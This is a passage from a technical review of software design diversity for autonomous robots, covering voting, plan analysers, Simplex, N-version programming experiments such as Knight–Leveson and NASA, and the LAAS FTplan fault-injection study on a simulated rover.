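A vote might work if each planner listed every manoeuvre it would accept, not just the one it prefers. If A accepts left or braking, B accepts right or braking, and C accepts only braking, then all three accept braking. The lists would be far too long for a whole mission, so it would be more practical for planner B to check A's plan against B's own domain model. This could expose a mistake in A's model that B's model does not share. However, a rejection would not show which model was wrong, and the plan might first need translating. For example, of the two models that the LAAS group later wrote for its simulated rover, one describes positions by coordinates and the other by named points.

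### Voting on what the robot perceives

Voting is much more promising for quantities that have one true value, such as the position of the crate. If the camera software puts it at 5.0 metres, the radar software at 5.1 and the laser software at 9.3, it is reasonable to suspect the laser software even without knowing the crate's true position. The two diverse programs in each Airbus A320 flight control computer also compare low-level quantities, namely the outputs they calculate from the same inputs.

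When several objects are in view, the adjudicator first has to work out which reports refer to the same object. One version may report two pedestrians side by side while another reports a single wide object. If the adjudicator pairs the reports wrongly, it may average the positions of two different people and put a pedestrian in the empty space between them.

A majority vote may be the wrong rule even for a yes-or-no question, such as whether an object exists. Suppose that in a hard situation each of three versions misses a pedestrian with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A majority vote misses the pedestrian with probability 0.10, while a robot that responds whenever any version reports one misses the pedestrian with probability 0.008. But if each version also reports a nonexistent pedestrian in 1 per cent of readings, again independently, responding to any report gives false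 alarms in about 3 per cent of readings, compared with 0.03 per cent for the majority vote. A slow delivery robot might tolerate that rate, but it could be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

No rule of this kind helps when all versions miss the same pedestrian. Voting on perception also does not detect a faulty domain model, because a planner using that model can make a bad plan even from accurate positions.

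### Checks before and during execution

To protect the planner itself, the robot needs a way to judge a plan without comparing it with another. Powell and colleagues list four mechanisms: a watchdog timer, a plan analyser, a detector for failed actions and a goal checker.

A watchdog timer requires the least information. It catches a planner that is stuck or too slow, and its designer only has to decide how long the robot can wait. It cannot catch a bad plan that arrives on time. It also cannot distinguish a planner that will never finish from one that needs another second to solve a hard problem. If the problem is hard, the backup planner that takes over has to solve it too, with less time left.

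A plan analyser is an acceptance test that the robot applies to a plan before carrying it out. For a rover, it might add up the energy each action needs and compare the total with the battery charge, or check that the rover will be free to transmit whenever an orbiter passes overhead. Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one, and the planner can make it easier by supplying intermediate results, such as the charge it expects after each action. But planners often leave the timing of actions open so that the robot can adapt, and the analyser then has to consider every timing the plan allows.

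Which mistakes the analyser can catch depends on where its constraints come from. If they come from the planner's own domain model, the analyser will find mistakes in the search but not in the model. A plan that allows ten minutes for a drive that takes twenty-five will pass, because the planner and analyser use the same ten-minute estimate. Someone could write the constraints separately, but the analyser would then be another diverse version, with the same risk of coincident failure. Powell and colleagues name related faults between a version and the acceptance test as one of the main causes of failure in recovery blocks.

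A plan can also satisfy every constraint and still be poor. A rover that stays still, for example, breaks no rule about energy or collisions. The analyser can require the plan to include all five photographs, but if the planner reports that it can reach only four rocks, the analyser would have to search for a route itself to check this.

False rejections also matter. Suppose 5 per cent of plans are bad, and the analyser rejects 90 per cent of bad plans and 10 per cent of good ones. Then about two out of three rejected plans are good. If the second planner is less reliable than the first, many of these rejections will lead to a worse plan.

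The other two mechanisms work while the robot is carrying out the plan. One detects failed actions, and the other checks whether the robot has achieved its goals. They can catch consequences of mistakes nobody foresaw, because they check what happened rather than what the model predicted. They still need suitable sensors. A robot can easily confirm that its camera has stored a picture, but confirming that the picture shows the right rock is harder.

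The main weakness of simpler monitors is that they act late. A more thorough monitor works back from the goal through the remaining actions, lists the conditions each one requires, and regularly checks that they still hold. If a rover needs half its battery charge for the return journey, the monitor can warn of a shortfall before the rover sets off. But its list comes from the domain model, so it will not check a condition that the model omits.

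The recovery formula *d* × *r* × *s* shows why early and late checks are worth combining. Suppose, for illustration, that the second planner handles 90 per cent of recoverable cases. If a plan analyser catches 60 per cent of bad plans before the robot moves, when recovery is always possible, the system recovers from 54 per cent of bad plans. If checks during execution catch 95 per cent, but only 30 per cent of those are still recoverable, the system recovers from 26 per cent. With both, it recovers from 64 per cent, assuming the late checks catch the same share of the bad plans that the analyser misses.

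### Safety bags and Simplex

A safety bag checks individual commands and does not need the plan. In the corridor example, it might block any command to drive forward when an object lies in the robot's path within its stopping distance. It would allow the robot to pass on the left, pass on the right or brake, so having several good answers causes no difficulty. The designers need only a short list of rules and a way to measure the quantities in them.

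This simplicity limits what a safety bag can catch. Each command in a sequence may be permissible even though the sequence leads the rover into a gully it cannot leave. A safety bag also misses a robot's failure to transmit its data, because the robot has issued no forbidden command. Blocking a command may also be dangerous, for example if the robot is already moving and the command would have steered it away from the crate.

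The Simplex architecture, which comes from control engineering, addresses this last weakness by adding a second controller. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the robot, while a simple, thoroughly analysed one stands by. Engineers calculate in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. Several times a second, a switch checks whether the robot might leave this set before the next check. If it might, the simple controller takes over.

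Suppose the simple controller can only brake. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels 0.4 metres before the brakes act and another metre while slowing at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1.4 metres to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second, the robot can move another 0.2 metres between checks. The simple controller must therefore take over when the crate is less than 1.6 metres ahead.

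Simplex is a form of design diversity in which the two versions are deliberately unequal. Nobody has to decide whether the complex controller's command was the best one, or even understand how it was produced. But the engineers need a reliable description of how the robot moves, including under the worst disturbances it may meet. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot in the example needs 2.4 metres to stop, so switching to the simple controller at 1.6 metres is too late. The calculation is harder for a drone because stopping the motors is not safe, so the simple controller has to make it hover or land.

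Simplex also does not correct a plan that is safe but wrong. If the planner sends the rover to the wrong rock by a safe route, the simple controller never takes over. Where only safety matters, though, the simple controller and its switch could plausibly serve as Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" channel.

### What a failed action reveals

A failure detected during execution does not show whether the model or the environment was to blame. If a rover is only halfway to a rock when it should have arrived, the cause could be a boulder, a slipping wheel or a wrong driving time in the model, and all three would look much the same. Success does not prove the model correct either, because a faulty model can produce good plans for years if the missions never involve the faulty part.

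After a plan fails, FTplan, the component that coordinates the planners in the LAAS design, switches to a different planner if one is available, without attempting a diagnosis. It keeps the old planner for later use because that planner may not have been at fault. Powell and colleagues add that even a faulty planner may still work well in situations that do not activate its fault. If every planner in turn fails to find a plan from the same state, FTplan alerts the operator so that the robot can go into a safe state.

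Switching models is sensible when both are equally good. The robot needs the other model if the first one caused the problem, and it loses little by switching if the environment did. The cause matters more when one model is mature and the other is new.

Suppose that after a plan fails, replanning with the mature model succeeds with probability 0.9 if the environment caused the failure and 0.1 if the model did. Replanning with the new model succeeds with probability 0.7 in either case. The robot should then switch to the new model only if the probability that the mature model was at fault is above 0.25. If that probability is initially 0.1, the robot should replan with the mature model, which succeeds with probability 0.82. If that attempt also fails, the probability of a model fault rises to 0.5. Another attempt with the mature model would then succeed with probability 0.5, so the robot should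 switch.

The extra attempt uses battery charge and time, and a rover whose model omits soft sand may get stuck permanently the second time. When a failed attempt can do lasting damage, it may be better to switch at once, even to a less mature model. Plan repair keeps the usable parts of a failed plan while the planner works on the rest. This saves time if a boulder caused the failure, but if the model was wrong, the parts the robot keeps may contain the same mistake.

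A robot can collect some evidence about the cause by comparing predictions with results. If one drive out of twenty took much longer than predicted, an obstacle is a likely explanation. If all twenty took about two and a half times as long as predicted, the driving times in the model are probably wrong, unless the ground has changed or the motors have worn. Engineers also need this evidence, because a planner that always recovers by switching can hide a fault they would otherwise have corrected.

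### Whether a partial specification is enough

An acceptance test for a robot's behaviour in an open environment arguably needs only a partial specification, so the lack of a complete one may not rule out testing. "Do not hit anything" is far shorter than a description of how to cross a town, and it applies equally to a robot that goes left, goes right or brakes. Having many valid plans is therefore not a problem, because all of them can pass.

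A rule that covers only a small part of the task may still require a lot of information about the world. To apply "do not hit anything", the checker has to locate the things that the robot might hit. If it gets their positions from the same neural network as the planner, and the network misses a pedestrian, a plan to drive through the pedestrian will pass. Similarly, a rule about stopping distance is short, but the checker cannot apply it properly on a wet floor without estimating how slippery the floor is.

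This objection is much weaker for rules about the robot itself. Its battery charge, the position of its arm and the time of the next orbiter pass are comparatively easy to measure or calculate, and a checker can use them without interpreting a camera image. For rules about the surroundings, designers can give the checker its own sensor or have it treat any space it cannot see as occupied, though the robot will then make more unnecessary stops. Partial specifications therefore protect well against faulty reasoning and mistakes about the robot's own limits, but less well against objects and conditions that the sensors or software fail to recognise.

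The consistent comparison problem also returns in a milder form. If planner and checker both require half a metre of clearance, the planner may measure 0.51 metres and the checker 0.49, so the checker will reject a sound plan. Unlike in a vote between equals, a margin solves the problem. If the two measurements never differ by more than 0.1 metres, a planner that aims for 0.6 metres will always satisfy a checker that requires 0.5. However, the robot will then refuse some gaps it could have passed through safely.

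## Controlled experiments with conventional programs

Eckhardt and Lee explained why separately written versions of a program tend to fail together, but only experiments can show how often real versions do. Since the 1970s, researchers have had several teams write the same program and have then run all the versions on the same inputs.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson reported the best known of these experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads a set of simulated radar points, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

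Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions in Pascal from one specification. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email. They gave everyone the same function for comparing fractions, so that rounding differences would not look like failures. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests differed between versions, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

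Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. They compared the outputs with those of a 28th, "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 intermediate and final results differed from the gold program's. Each input stood for an unusual radar event. If such events happen every ten minutes, a million of them amount to about twenty years of use.

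The versions were reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on 0.0007 of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 0.01. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, but the excess was about 100 standard deviations, far more than that level requires.

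The excess is much larger for bigger groups of versions. If versions failed independently, the expected number of inputs, out of the million, on which three or more fail would be less than one. The actual number was 704, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

In some pairs, one version failed on every input on which the other failed. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the other university, failed on all of them. Versions 12 and 14 both failed on all 71 inputs on which version 7 failed, so a vote among the three would have been no better than version 7 alone. Yet version 7 never failed on the same input as version 22, which had by far the most failures.

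### Which mistakes coincided

The versions contained 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one version. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from the specification. One was a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

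Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine changes very slowly near zero, so two different small angles can have the same computed cosine at limited precision. This shared misunderstanding made each of the four versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one failed on the same input only eight times.

Conversely, different mistakes can cause coincident failures. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults behind the 27 programs' joint failures. Many of these faults looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the program. Error masking may be part of the explanation, because the launch decision contains many "or" operations. Bishop estimates that masking alone could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as frequent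 as independence would imply, and suggests that the task may be close to a worst case. One therefore cannot assume the same tenfold excess in other software.

Some pairs of faults never make two versions fail together. Bishop describes a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software, for which teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a reactor protection program. The researchers switched on individual faults and measured how often each pair made both programs fail at once. Some pairs never did, because one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so at least one program was always right. Similarly, if one obstacle detector only missed objects and another only reported objects that weren't there, they would never both be wrong at once, although the adjudicator would still have to decide which output to use.

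### The dispute

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" rather than proper N-version programming, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the problem was too small and that the rules on communication were too loose. Avizienis's group at UCLA had since written six flight control programs under stricter rules and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

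Knight and Leveson replied that they had isolated their programmers in the same way, and that their versions were more reliable than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. They also noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

Their strongest point is that the UCLA group's low count of identical faults does not show that coincident failures were rare, since different faults can make versions fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test independence. A later NASA experiment, which used methods close to UCLA's and had Kelly on its team, tested for independence and also rejected it.

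Joseph objected that a vote returns a wrong answer only if the wrong versions agree with each other, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority of versions failed. They replied that a system that returns no answer has also failed. That is true of a system that must keep running, but one that can stop safely benefits when the wrong outputs differ. However, when Knight and Leveson voted again on each of the 241 yes-or-no results separately, their figures did not change, so the failing versions must have been wrong about the same things.

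The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Knight and Leveson had concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, and that its use in crucial systems should wait for more evidence. They had not concluded that it does not work.

### Three versions or one good one

Powell and colleagues cite a 1997 article by Hatton, "N-Version Design vs. One Good Version", which analysed the same million tests differently and found that diversity gave a substantial improvement over a single version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) examined his argument in "N-version design Versus one Good Version" and calculated the size of the gain. Averaged over all possible groups of three versions, a majority vote failed on 0.000037 of the inputs, compared with 0.00070 for a single version. Voting therefore made failures 19 times rarer, whereas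 it would have made them about 640 times rarer if the versions had failed independently.

A factor of 19 is a valuable improvement, but much of it is due to version 22, which accounted for half of all the failures. Most of these failures were unique to version 22, so the other versions could outvote it. Without version 22, the factor drops to 11. Eight of the 27 versions also failed less often on their own than the average group of three. A developer with one of those eight would not have needed voting, but all 27 versions looked equally good after 200 tests. Part of the benefit of diversity is therefore protection against unknowingly choosing a bad version.

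According to Littlewood and colleagues, Hatton went further and argued that three versions of ordinary quality should be more reliable than one "state-of-the-art" version that costs the same, and that the advantage should grow as the versions improve. To test this, they imitated a better development process by removing the worst versions one at a time. The factor fell to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 59 after ten and 92 after fifteen. These results broadly agree with Hatton's argument, although by then few joint failures were left to count.

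### The NASA experiment

The NASA data show a different pattern. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program for an inertial measurement unit, an instrument with more sensors than it strictly needs. The program has to work out which sensors have failed and calculate the acceleration from the rest, which is closer to a robot's work than a launch decision is. Eckhardt and colleagues ran each version on about 900,000 inputs and published the results in 1991 in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The tests covered six conditions with different simulated sensor failures. Littlewood and colleagues compared a single version with a vote of three in each condition:

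| Single version fails | Vote of three fails | Failures rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000038 | 0.000018 | 2 |
| 0.000073 | 0.000017 | 4 |
| 0.000083 | 0.000017 | 5 |
| 0.00047 | 0.00014 | 3 |
| 0.0064 | 0.00010 | 64 |
| 0.029 | 0.0024 | 12 |

Voting helped most where single versions were least reliable, the opposite of what Hatton expected. It is hard to give a single figure for the gain from the table, because the overall gain depends on how often each condition occurs. Bishop gives an overall factor of only 4.

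Results varied widely around the average. According to Bishop, between 60 and 80 per cent of the possible groups of three masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while about one group in ten reduced failures by a fifth or less. The poor groups contained nearly identical faults, mostly because programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. The specification was evidently hard to follow, since each team asked an average of 150 questions about it.

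Two quite different faults in the code that diagnoses sensors also caused many joint failures. Faults in this code are most likely to show when a sensor fails, so versions with different faults there tend to fail together. A robot whose versions each diagnose the same sensors could have this problem too, however differently its programmers wrote them.

### Whether better versions gain more

In the largest study, van der Meulen and Revilla analysed more than 36,000 existing programs that people had submitted to a website as solutions to programming problems. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) report two of the study's conclusions in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*. The benefit of using several versions shrinks as the individual versions become more reliable, as in the NASA data. Using different programming languages also made the programs more diverse. For example, programmers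 were more likely to get a loop wrong in C than in Pascal.

In the experiments Bishop reviews, however, the choice of language had little to do with the number of shared faults or how well the programs performed after acceptance testing. The two findings are compatible if using different languages mainly keeps programs from sharing slips, such as a loop that runs once too often, since testing removes many of these anyway.

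Shared mistakes seem to survive testing better than individual ones. In an experiment on reactor software at Karlsruhe, 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but so did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Similarly, in the UCLA experiment, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included one identical pair, and the five that testing found afterwards included another. Shimeall and Leveson, who compared testing with fault tolerance on eight versions of a program, found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind coincident failures. Testers probably overlook the same cases as programmers.

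Whether better versions gain more may therefore depend on how they were improved. Ordinary testing removes scattered faults first and leaves the shared ones, so the gain shrinks. Work on the specification can remove shared faults as well. In a later flight control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, the teams asked only 11 questions each about the specification. Bishop reports that after the first round of acceptance tests, a vote of three was 13 times as reliable as a single version, or 58 times with the voting system's ability to correct errors. After a second round, 11 of the 12 versions had no known fault, so the remaining one would have lost any vote of three, but almost any single version would have done as well as a vote.

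Even after these experiments, Cai, Lyu and Vouk called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in their 2005 paper *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which compared a newer set of programs with NASA's.

### Recovery blocks and the cost of a second version

Most experiments tested voting, but robots are more likely to use something like a recovery block. In the main trial of recovery blocks, by Anderson and colleagues in 1985, professional programmers wrote a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines. Ashmore and colleagues report that the recovery blocks dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74 per cent.

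This is a measured counterpart of the product *d* × *r* × *s* in the recovery formula. Anderson's team believed that their prototype mechanism for saving and restoring the program's state was a limiting factor. If so, recovery can be difficult even in a conventional program, whose state can in principle be restored.

The trial also produced one of the few published cost figures. Powell and colleagues cite an estimate of 60 per cent extra cost, within the range of 42 to 71 per cent from the real system mentioned earlier. That range excludes the requirements specification, which the developers wrote only once for the whole system. It also stops at system test, so it excludes maintenance, which requires making each change in every version. Anderson's system also needed more memory and ran more slowly.

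Both figures are well below the 100 per cent that a second version would add if it shared nothing with the first. It is harder to judge whether the money was well spent. Knight and Leveson say in their reply that Shimeall and Leveson's was the only university experiment to compare N-version programming with spending the same resources on better testing or formal verification.

### Programs written by language models

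Much of the case against software diversity rested on its cost. Shape of Code notes that language models have since made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started experimenting with many implementations of one specification.

Programs produced cheaply by one language model may not be diverse, because they come from the same training data and the same weights. The students in Virginia and California at least had different teachers. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the difficulty of an input is the probability that the model writes a program that fails on it. If the model gets the geometry of three points on a line wrong, it may do so in most of its programs, and voting among them would not help. Using several models corresponds to Littlewood and Miller's mixing of methods. It helps to the extent that the models' programs are likely to fail on different inputs, and they may not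 differ much if the models were trained on much the same public code.

Researchers could measure this by repeating the Knight–Leveson experiment with programs from one model and from several, since the original specification is public. But that specification, or solutions to it, may be in a model's training data, so a new problem would be a fairer test.

### A reference answer for every input

Knight and Leveson could count coincident failures only because the gold program gave them the right output for each of the million inputs. Some earlier experimenters had no such reference and assumed that versions were correct when they agreed, so they could not have noticed a mistake that all the versions shared. In the Project on Diverse Software, the three final programs agreed and the researchers regarded them as perfect, until a comparison with later versions exposed a shared fault caused by an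 incorrect acceptance test.

Nobody can write a gold program for a robot's planner, because many different plans may be acceptable. Researchers can instead judge the outcome of a mission, for example by counting the photographs a rover brings back, but a mission may fail because of the terrain or succeed by luck.

It is also hard to give two robot versions the same series of inputs. A launch decision had no effect on the next set of radar points, but a robot that turns left meets different obstacles from one that turns right. Even the same software may not get the same test twice. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart in a simulator whose timing varied from run to run, and could not repeat their tests exactly. If one version fails in such a simulator and another succeeds,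 the second may have had an easier run.

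## Fault-injection experiments with diverse planning models

The LAAS group tested its proposal within two years of making it. In *Fault Tolerant Planning for Critical Robots*, Lussier, Gallien and colleagues (2007) used fault injection, which means deliberately putting faults into a system to see whether it tolerates them. They put faults into one of a simulated rover's planning models and measured how much a second, differently designed model helped by counting the goals the rover achieved. Powell and colleagues (2011) described the experiment again, with the algorithm and a summary of the results.

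### How FTplan works

FTplan, the coordinator, does no planning itself. Like a recovery block, it uses one planner at a time and switches to another when something goes wrong. Powell and colleagues also mention running all the planners in parallel, but their published algorithm and the prototype both use the planners sequentially. The robot has no backup for FTplan, so FTplan has to be simple enough for engineers to show, or at least assume, that it has no faults.

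FTplan keeps track of three things: the goals that are still attainable, the planners that have failed to deliver a usable plan from the robot's present situation, and the planner whose plan most recently failed during execution. It then works in a cycle:

1. FTplan chooses a planner that has not yet failed in the present situation. It passes over the planner whose plan last failed during execution, unless no other is left.
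2. It starts a watchdog timer and asks the chosen planner for a plan.
3. If the time runs out before a plan arrives, FTplan records the planner as failed and goes back to step 1.
4. If a plan arrives in time, a plan analyser checks it. If the plan breaks a constraint, FTplan records the planner as failed and goes back to step 1.
5. If the plan passes, FTplan clears its record of failed planners and the robot carries out the plan.
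6. When execution ends, FTplan updates the list of attainable goals. If the plan failed, FTplan notes which planner made it. If any goals remain, the cycle starts again.

FTplan clears the record in step 5 because the robot is about to move, and a planner that found no plan from one place may find one from another. It also lets planners try again after their plans fail, since the planners may not have caused the failure.

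Suppose planner A's plan fails halfway to a rock. FTplan calls planner B for a new plan, but B runs out of time. A is the only planner that has not failed from this spot, so FTplan calls A again, even though A's last plan failed. If A also runs out of time, FTplan alerts the operator.

The algorithm raises this alarm only when the planners find no acceptable plan. If A and B both keep producing plans that look acceptable but then fail, step 5 clears the record each time and the alarm is never raised. The published algorithm does not limit how often this can happen, so the two planners could alternate until no goal is attainable. This could easily happen if both models have the same omission.

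### Two models of one rover

The prototype coordinated two instances of the same planner, IxTeT, which assigns values to a plan's variables step by step and checks that all the constraints still hold. The two instances used different domain models, but a bug in IxTeT's search could have affected both.

Model1 was mature, and a real robot had already used it several times indoors and outdoors. Model2 was new, and the group enforced diversity by making design choices that forced it to differ from Model1. Model1 gives the rover's position in Cartesian coordinates and lets it drive from any point to any other. Model2 uses symbols for particular places, such as the starting point and the position of each rock, and normally lets the rover drive only between these. Powell and colleagues consider the algorithms fundamentally different. A modeller who made a mistake in the geometry of Model1 would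 probably not repeat it in Model2, because Model2 involves less geometry.

The symbols complicated recovery. When a drive fails, the rover is usually somewhere between two named places, and Model2's ordinary driving action cannot start from there. The group therefore added a second driving action that takes the rover from an arbitrary point to a named one. A backup planner's model must be able to describe whatever situation the first planner's mistake has left the robot in, because the backup has to start from there.

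The models were otherwise alike. Both covered the same activities: preparing to move, preparing the camera, pointing it, taking a photo, communicating with the orbiter and driving. Neither could have planned any other kind of action a mission might have required.

### Faults, worlds and missions

The rover had to photograph rocks at known positions, communicate with an orbiter during fixed time windows and return to its starting point, without knowing beforehand where the obstacles were. The group built four worlds with increasingly difficult obstacles and four increasingly demanding missions, then paired each world with each mission, giving sixteen combinations. In the hardest combination, the rover started in the middle of a square 12 metres across, with five rocks to photograph, four communication windows and five long, thin obstacles. *Fault tolerant planning*, a later article on the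 LAAS work, describes the set-up as real robot software running on simulated hardware.

The researchers used the Sesame tool to create 28 mutations of Model1. A mutation is a small deliberate change, such as replacing one number in a constraint with another. They then compared Robot1, a rover with only the mutated Model1, with RobotFT, a rover that also had an unmutated Model2 and used FTplan to coordinate the two models.

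Even without faults, the same rover could achieve a goal in one run and miss it in the next, because the timing of its software varied. The group therefore ran each combination of world and mission three times, which made 48 runs for each mutation. A run took about 20 minutes, including preparation and data processing, so 28 mutations took 1,344 runs, or 448 hours, for each rover. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that statistical conclusions about individual combinations would need more repetitions than they had the resources to run.

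### What the second model gained

With faults in Model1, RobotFT missed a smaller share of its goals than Robot1 did. This held for photographs, communications and returns to the starting point, with or without the hardest world. Powell and colleagues also counted failed missions, treating a mission as failed if the rover missed even one goal. They report an improvement on this measure of 41 per cent in the three easier worlds and 29 per cent over all four.

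The paper does not state whether the drops of 41% in the first three worlds and 29% overall are relative reductions in failed missions or differences in percentage points, but relative reductions fit the two figures better. Since each world accounts for a quarter of the runs, differences in percentage points would mean that RobotFT failed about 7 points more often than Robot1 in the fourth world. With relative reductions, the second model could have made no difference in the fourth world if Robot1 failed there about 1.24 times as often as in the other worlds. That is plausible, because even a planner without faults often found no plan in the fourth world.

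On this reading, the second model saved about 40 per cent of the missions that Robot1 would have lost in the easier worlds. The recovery blocks in the naval command and control trial dealt with 74 per cent of potential failures, but the comparison is unfair to the rover because the naval trial counted each failure separately, whereas the hardest rover mission had ten goals and failed if the rover missed any of them. A rover that achieves each of ten goals with an independent probability of 0.9 completes only 35 per cent of its missions.

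The size of the gain is uncertain. A rover that achieves a goal 70 per cent of the time will achieve it in all three runs about a third of the time, so three runs are too few to learn much about any one combination. The averages use many more runs, but all the runs with one mutation test the same fault. The relevant sample for judging how the system would cope with other faults is therefore the 28 mutations, not the 1,344 runs. Powell and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusions to the set of faults they considered.

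*Fault tolerant planning* reports that the mechanisms greatly improved reliability with no significant impact on performance. The low computing overhead is expected in a sequential scheme, because the second planner runs only after the first one fails. Most of the extra work is in writing and maintaining the second model.

### Why one sound model did better

RobotFT with a faulty Model1 still achieved less than Robot1 did when its only model had no injected faults. Powell and colleagues attribute this to late detection. The prototype had a watchdog timer, a detector for failed actions and a goal checker, but no plan analyser, because designing one was "a research topic in its own right". Without one, the prototype did not perform the check in step 4, so the rover carried out every plan that arrived in time.

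How much this matters depends on the fault. If a mutation makes two constraints contradict each other, the planner finds no plan, the watchdog timer runs out, and Model2 takes over before the rover has moved, so the rover loses only some time. But suppose a mutation shortens the modelled driving time between two rocks from 60 seconds to 15. The planner produces a plan that looks good, but the rover arrives 45 seconds late and misses a communication window. The mission then counts as failed, even if Model2 plans the rest of it well.

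A plan analyser could have caught the second fault in advance if it had taken its driving times from a source other than Model1. Model2 might be the most convenient source, since the group had already written it. But the robot would then rely on Model2 both to detect errors and to recover from them, so a mistake shared by the two models would make both fail.

Besides late detection, a less capable second model may have contributed to the gap. The fault-free rover used the mature Model1 throughout, whereas RobotFT had to finish some missions with the new Model2. Separating the two explanations would require results for a rover using Model2 alone in the same sixteen combinations.

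### Faults in only one model

All 28 mutations were in Model1. If Model2 had been an unmutated copy of Model1, RobotFT would probably have done just as well, or better, since Model1 was the more mature model. Yet the two models would have had no diversity, and in a real robot the copy would have contained the same fault as the original. The gain therefore shows that FTplan can often detect a problem and switch to a sound model in time, but not that a separately designed model is likely to be sound where the first is faulty.

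Let *c* be the share of cases in which Model2 has a fault that makes it fail in the same situation as Model1. If Model2 saves 41 per cent of failed missions when it has no such fault and none when it does, it saves 0.41 × (1 − *c*) overall. This is 33 per cent with *c* = 0.2 and about 21 per cent with *c* = 0.5. The experiment injected faults only into Model1, which kept *c* close to zero. The remaining coincident failures came from obstacles that neither model could handle, or from any faults already in Model2.

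A next step would be to mutate both models. With 28 mutations in each, there are 784 pairs, and running each pair 48 times at 20 minutes per run would take about 523 days on one simulator. Researchers could test a sample of the pairs or use many simulators at once. But random mutations in two models would seldom correspond, so the results would probably make the models look more independent than they are. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, several programmers misunderstood the same piece of geometry, a shared mistake that a mutation tool would reproduce only by accident.

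Mutating a single model is an even poorer way to imitate an omission that both modellers make. Researchers could instead delete the same constraint from both models, such as one that keeps the rover off soft sand. FTplan would then switch between two planners that both send the rover into the sand.

An experiment like Knight and Leveson's would measure *c* more directly. Several people would each write a model of the same rover from the same requirements. Researchers would then run each model alone in the same worlds and count the missions in which two or more failed. Running twenty models on the sixteen combinations, three times each, would take 960 runs, or 320 hours. That is less than the LAAS group needed for Robot1 with its 28 mutations, and it would cover 190 pairs. Some coincident failures would come from obstacles that no model could overcome, so each combination would need at least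 one model that usually succeeds.

Language models could write some of the planning models, which would make the experiment cheaper, but *c* might be higher than for planning models written by people.

### Several plans from one model

Some similar-sounding research diversifies the plans instead of the planning models. A diverse planner gives the robot several different plans, all derived from a single description of the world.

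Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic*, built a planner that produces several different plans for robots that use a simulator in place of a written domain model. It uses linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "the rover photographs rock 2 before it contacts the orbiter". The researchers wanted several plans because a single plan may not suit the preferences of the robot or agent that has to use it. Ghasemi, Crafts and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Plans are Better than One*, start from a related problem. It is often hard to model fully what people want, especially when a robot works with them.

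In both cases the missing information is about which plan is preferable. If the description of the world is wrong instead, all the plans may be wrong. For example, if a model omits the soft sand between the rover and every rock, a planner could produce ten plans that visit the rocks in different orders, and the rover would get stuck in all of them.

Several plans from one model can still help if the fault affects only some of them. If the sand lies on one route and the plans use different routes, the rover may reach its goal on the second attempt, provided it can get out of the sand after the first. Powell and colleagues describe a similar technique for conventional programs, called data diversity, which reruns a program on slightly altered input. Many of the faults that remain after testing appear only for rare input values, so a small change may avoid them. The technique fails when the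 fault affects all inputs of a certain kind, just as ten plans fail when the sand surrounds every rock.

*Plan-Time Multi-Model Switching for Motion Planning* uses several models for a different purpose, to save planning time. The robot plans simple parts of its route with a coarse model of its own motion and difficult parts with a detailed one. The coarse model is less accurate by design, so it would be a poor check on the detailed one.

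### Planning for failed actions

In another line of research, "fault-tolerant planning" means making a plan that still works when some of its actions fail. In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Jensen, Veloso and Bryant give each action a likely primary effect and unlikely secondary effects, such as a gripper dropping what it was meant to hold. An *n*-fault tolerant plan reaches the goal if at most *n* such failures happen during execution.

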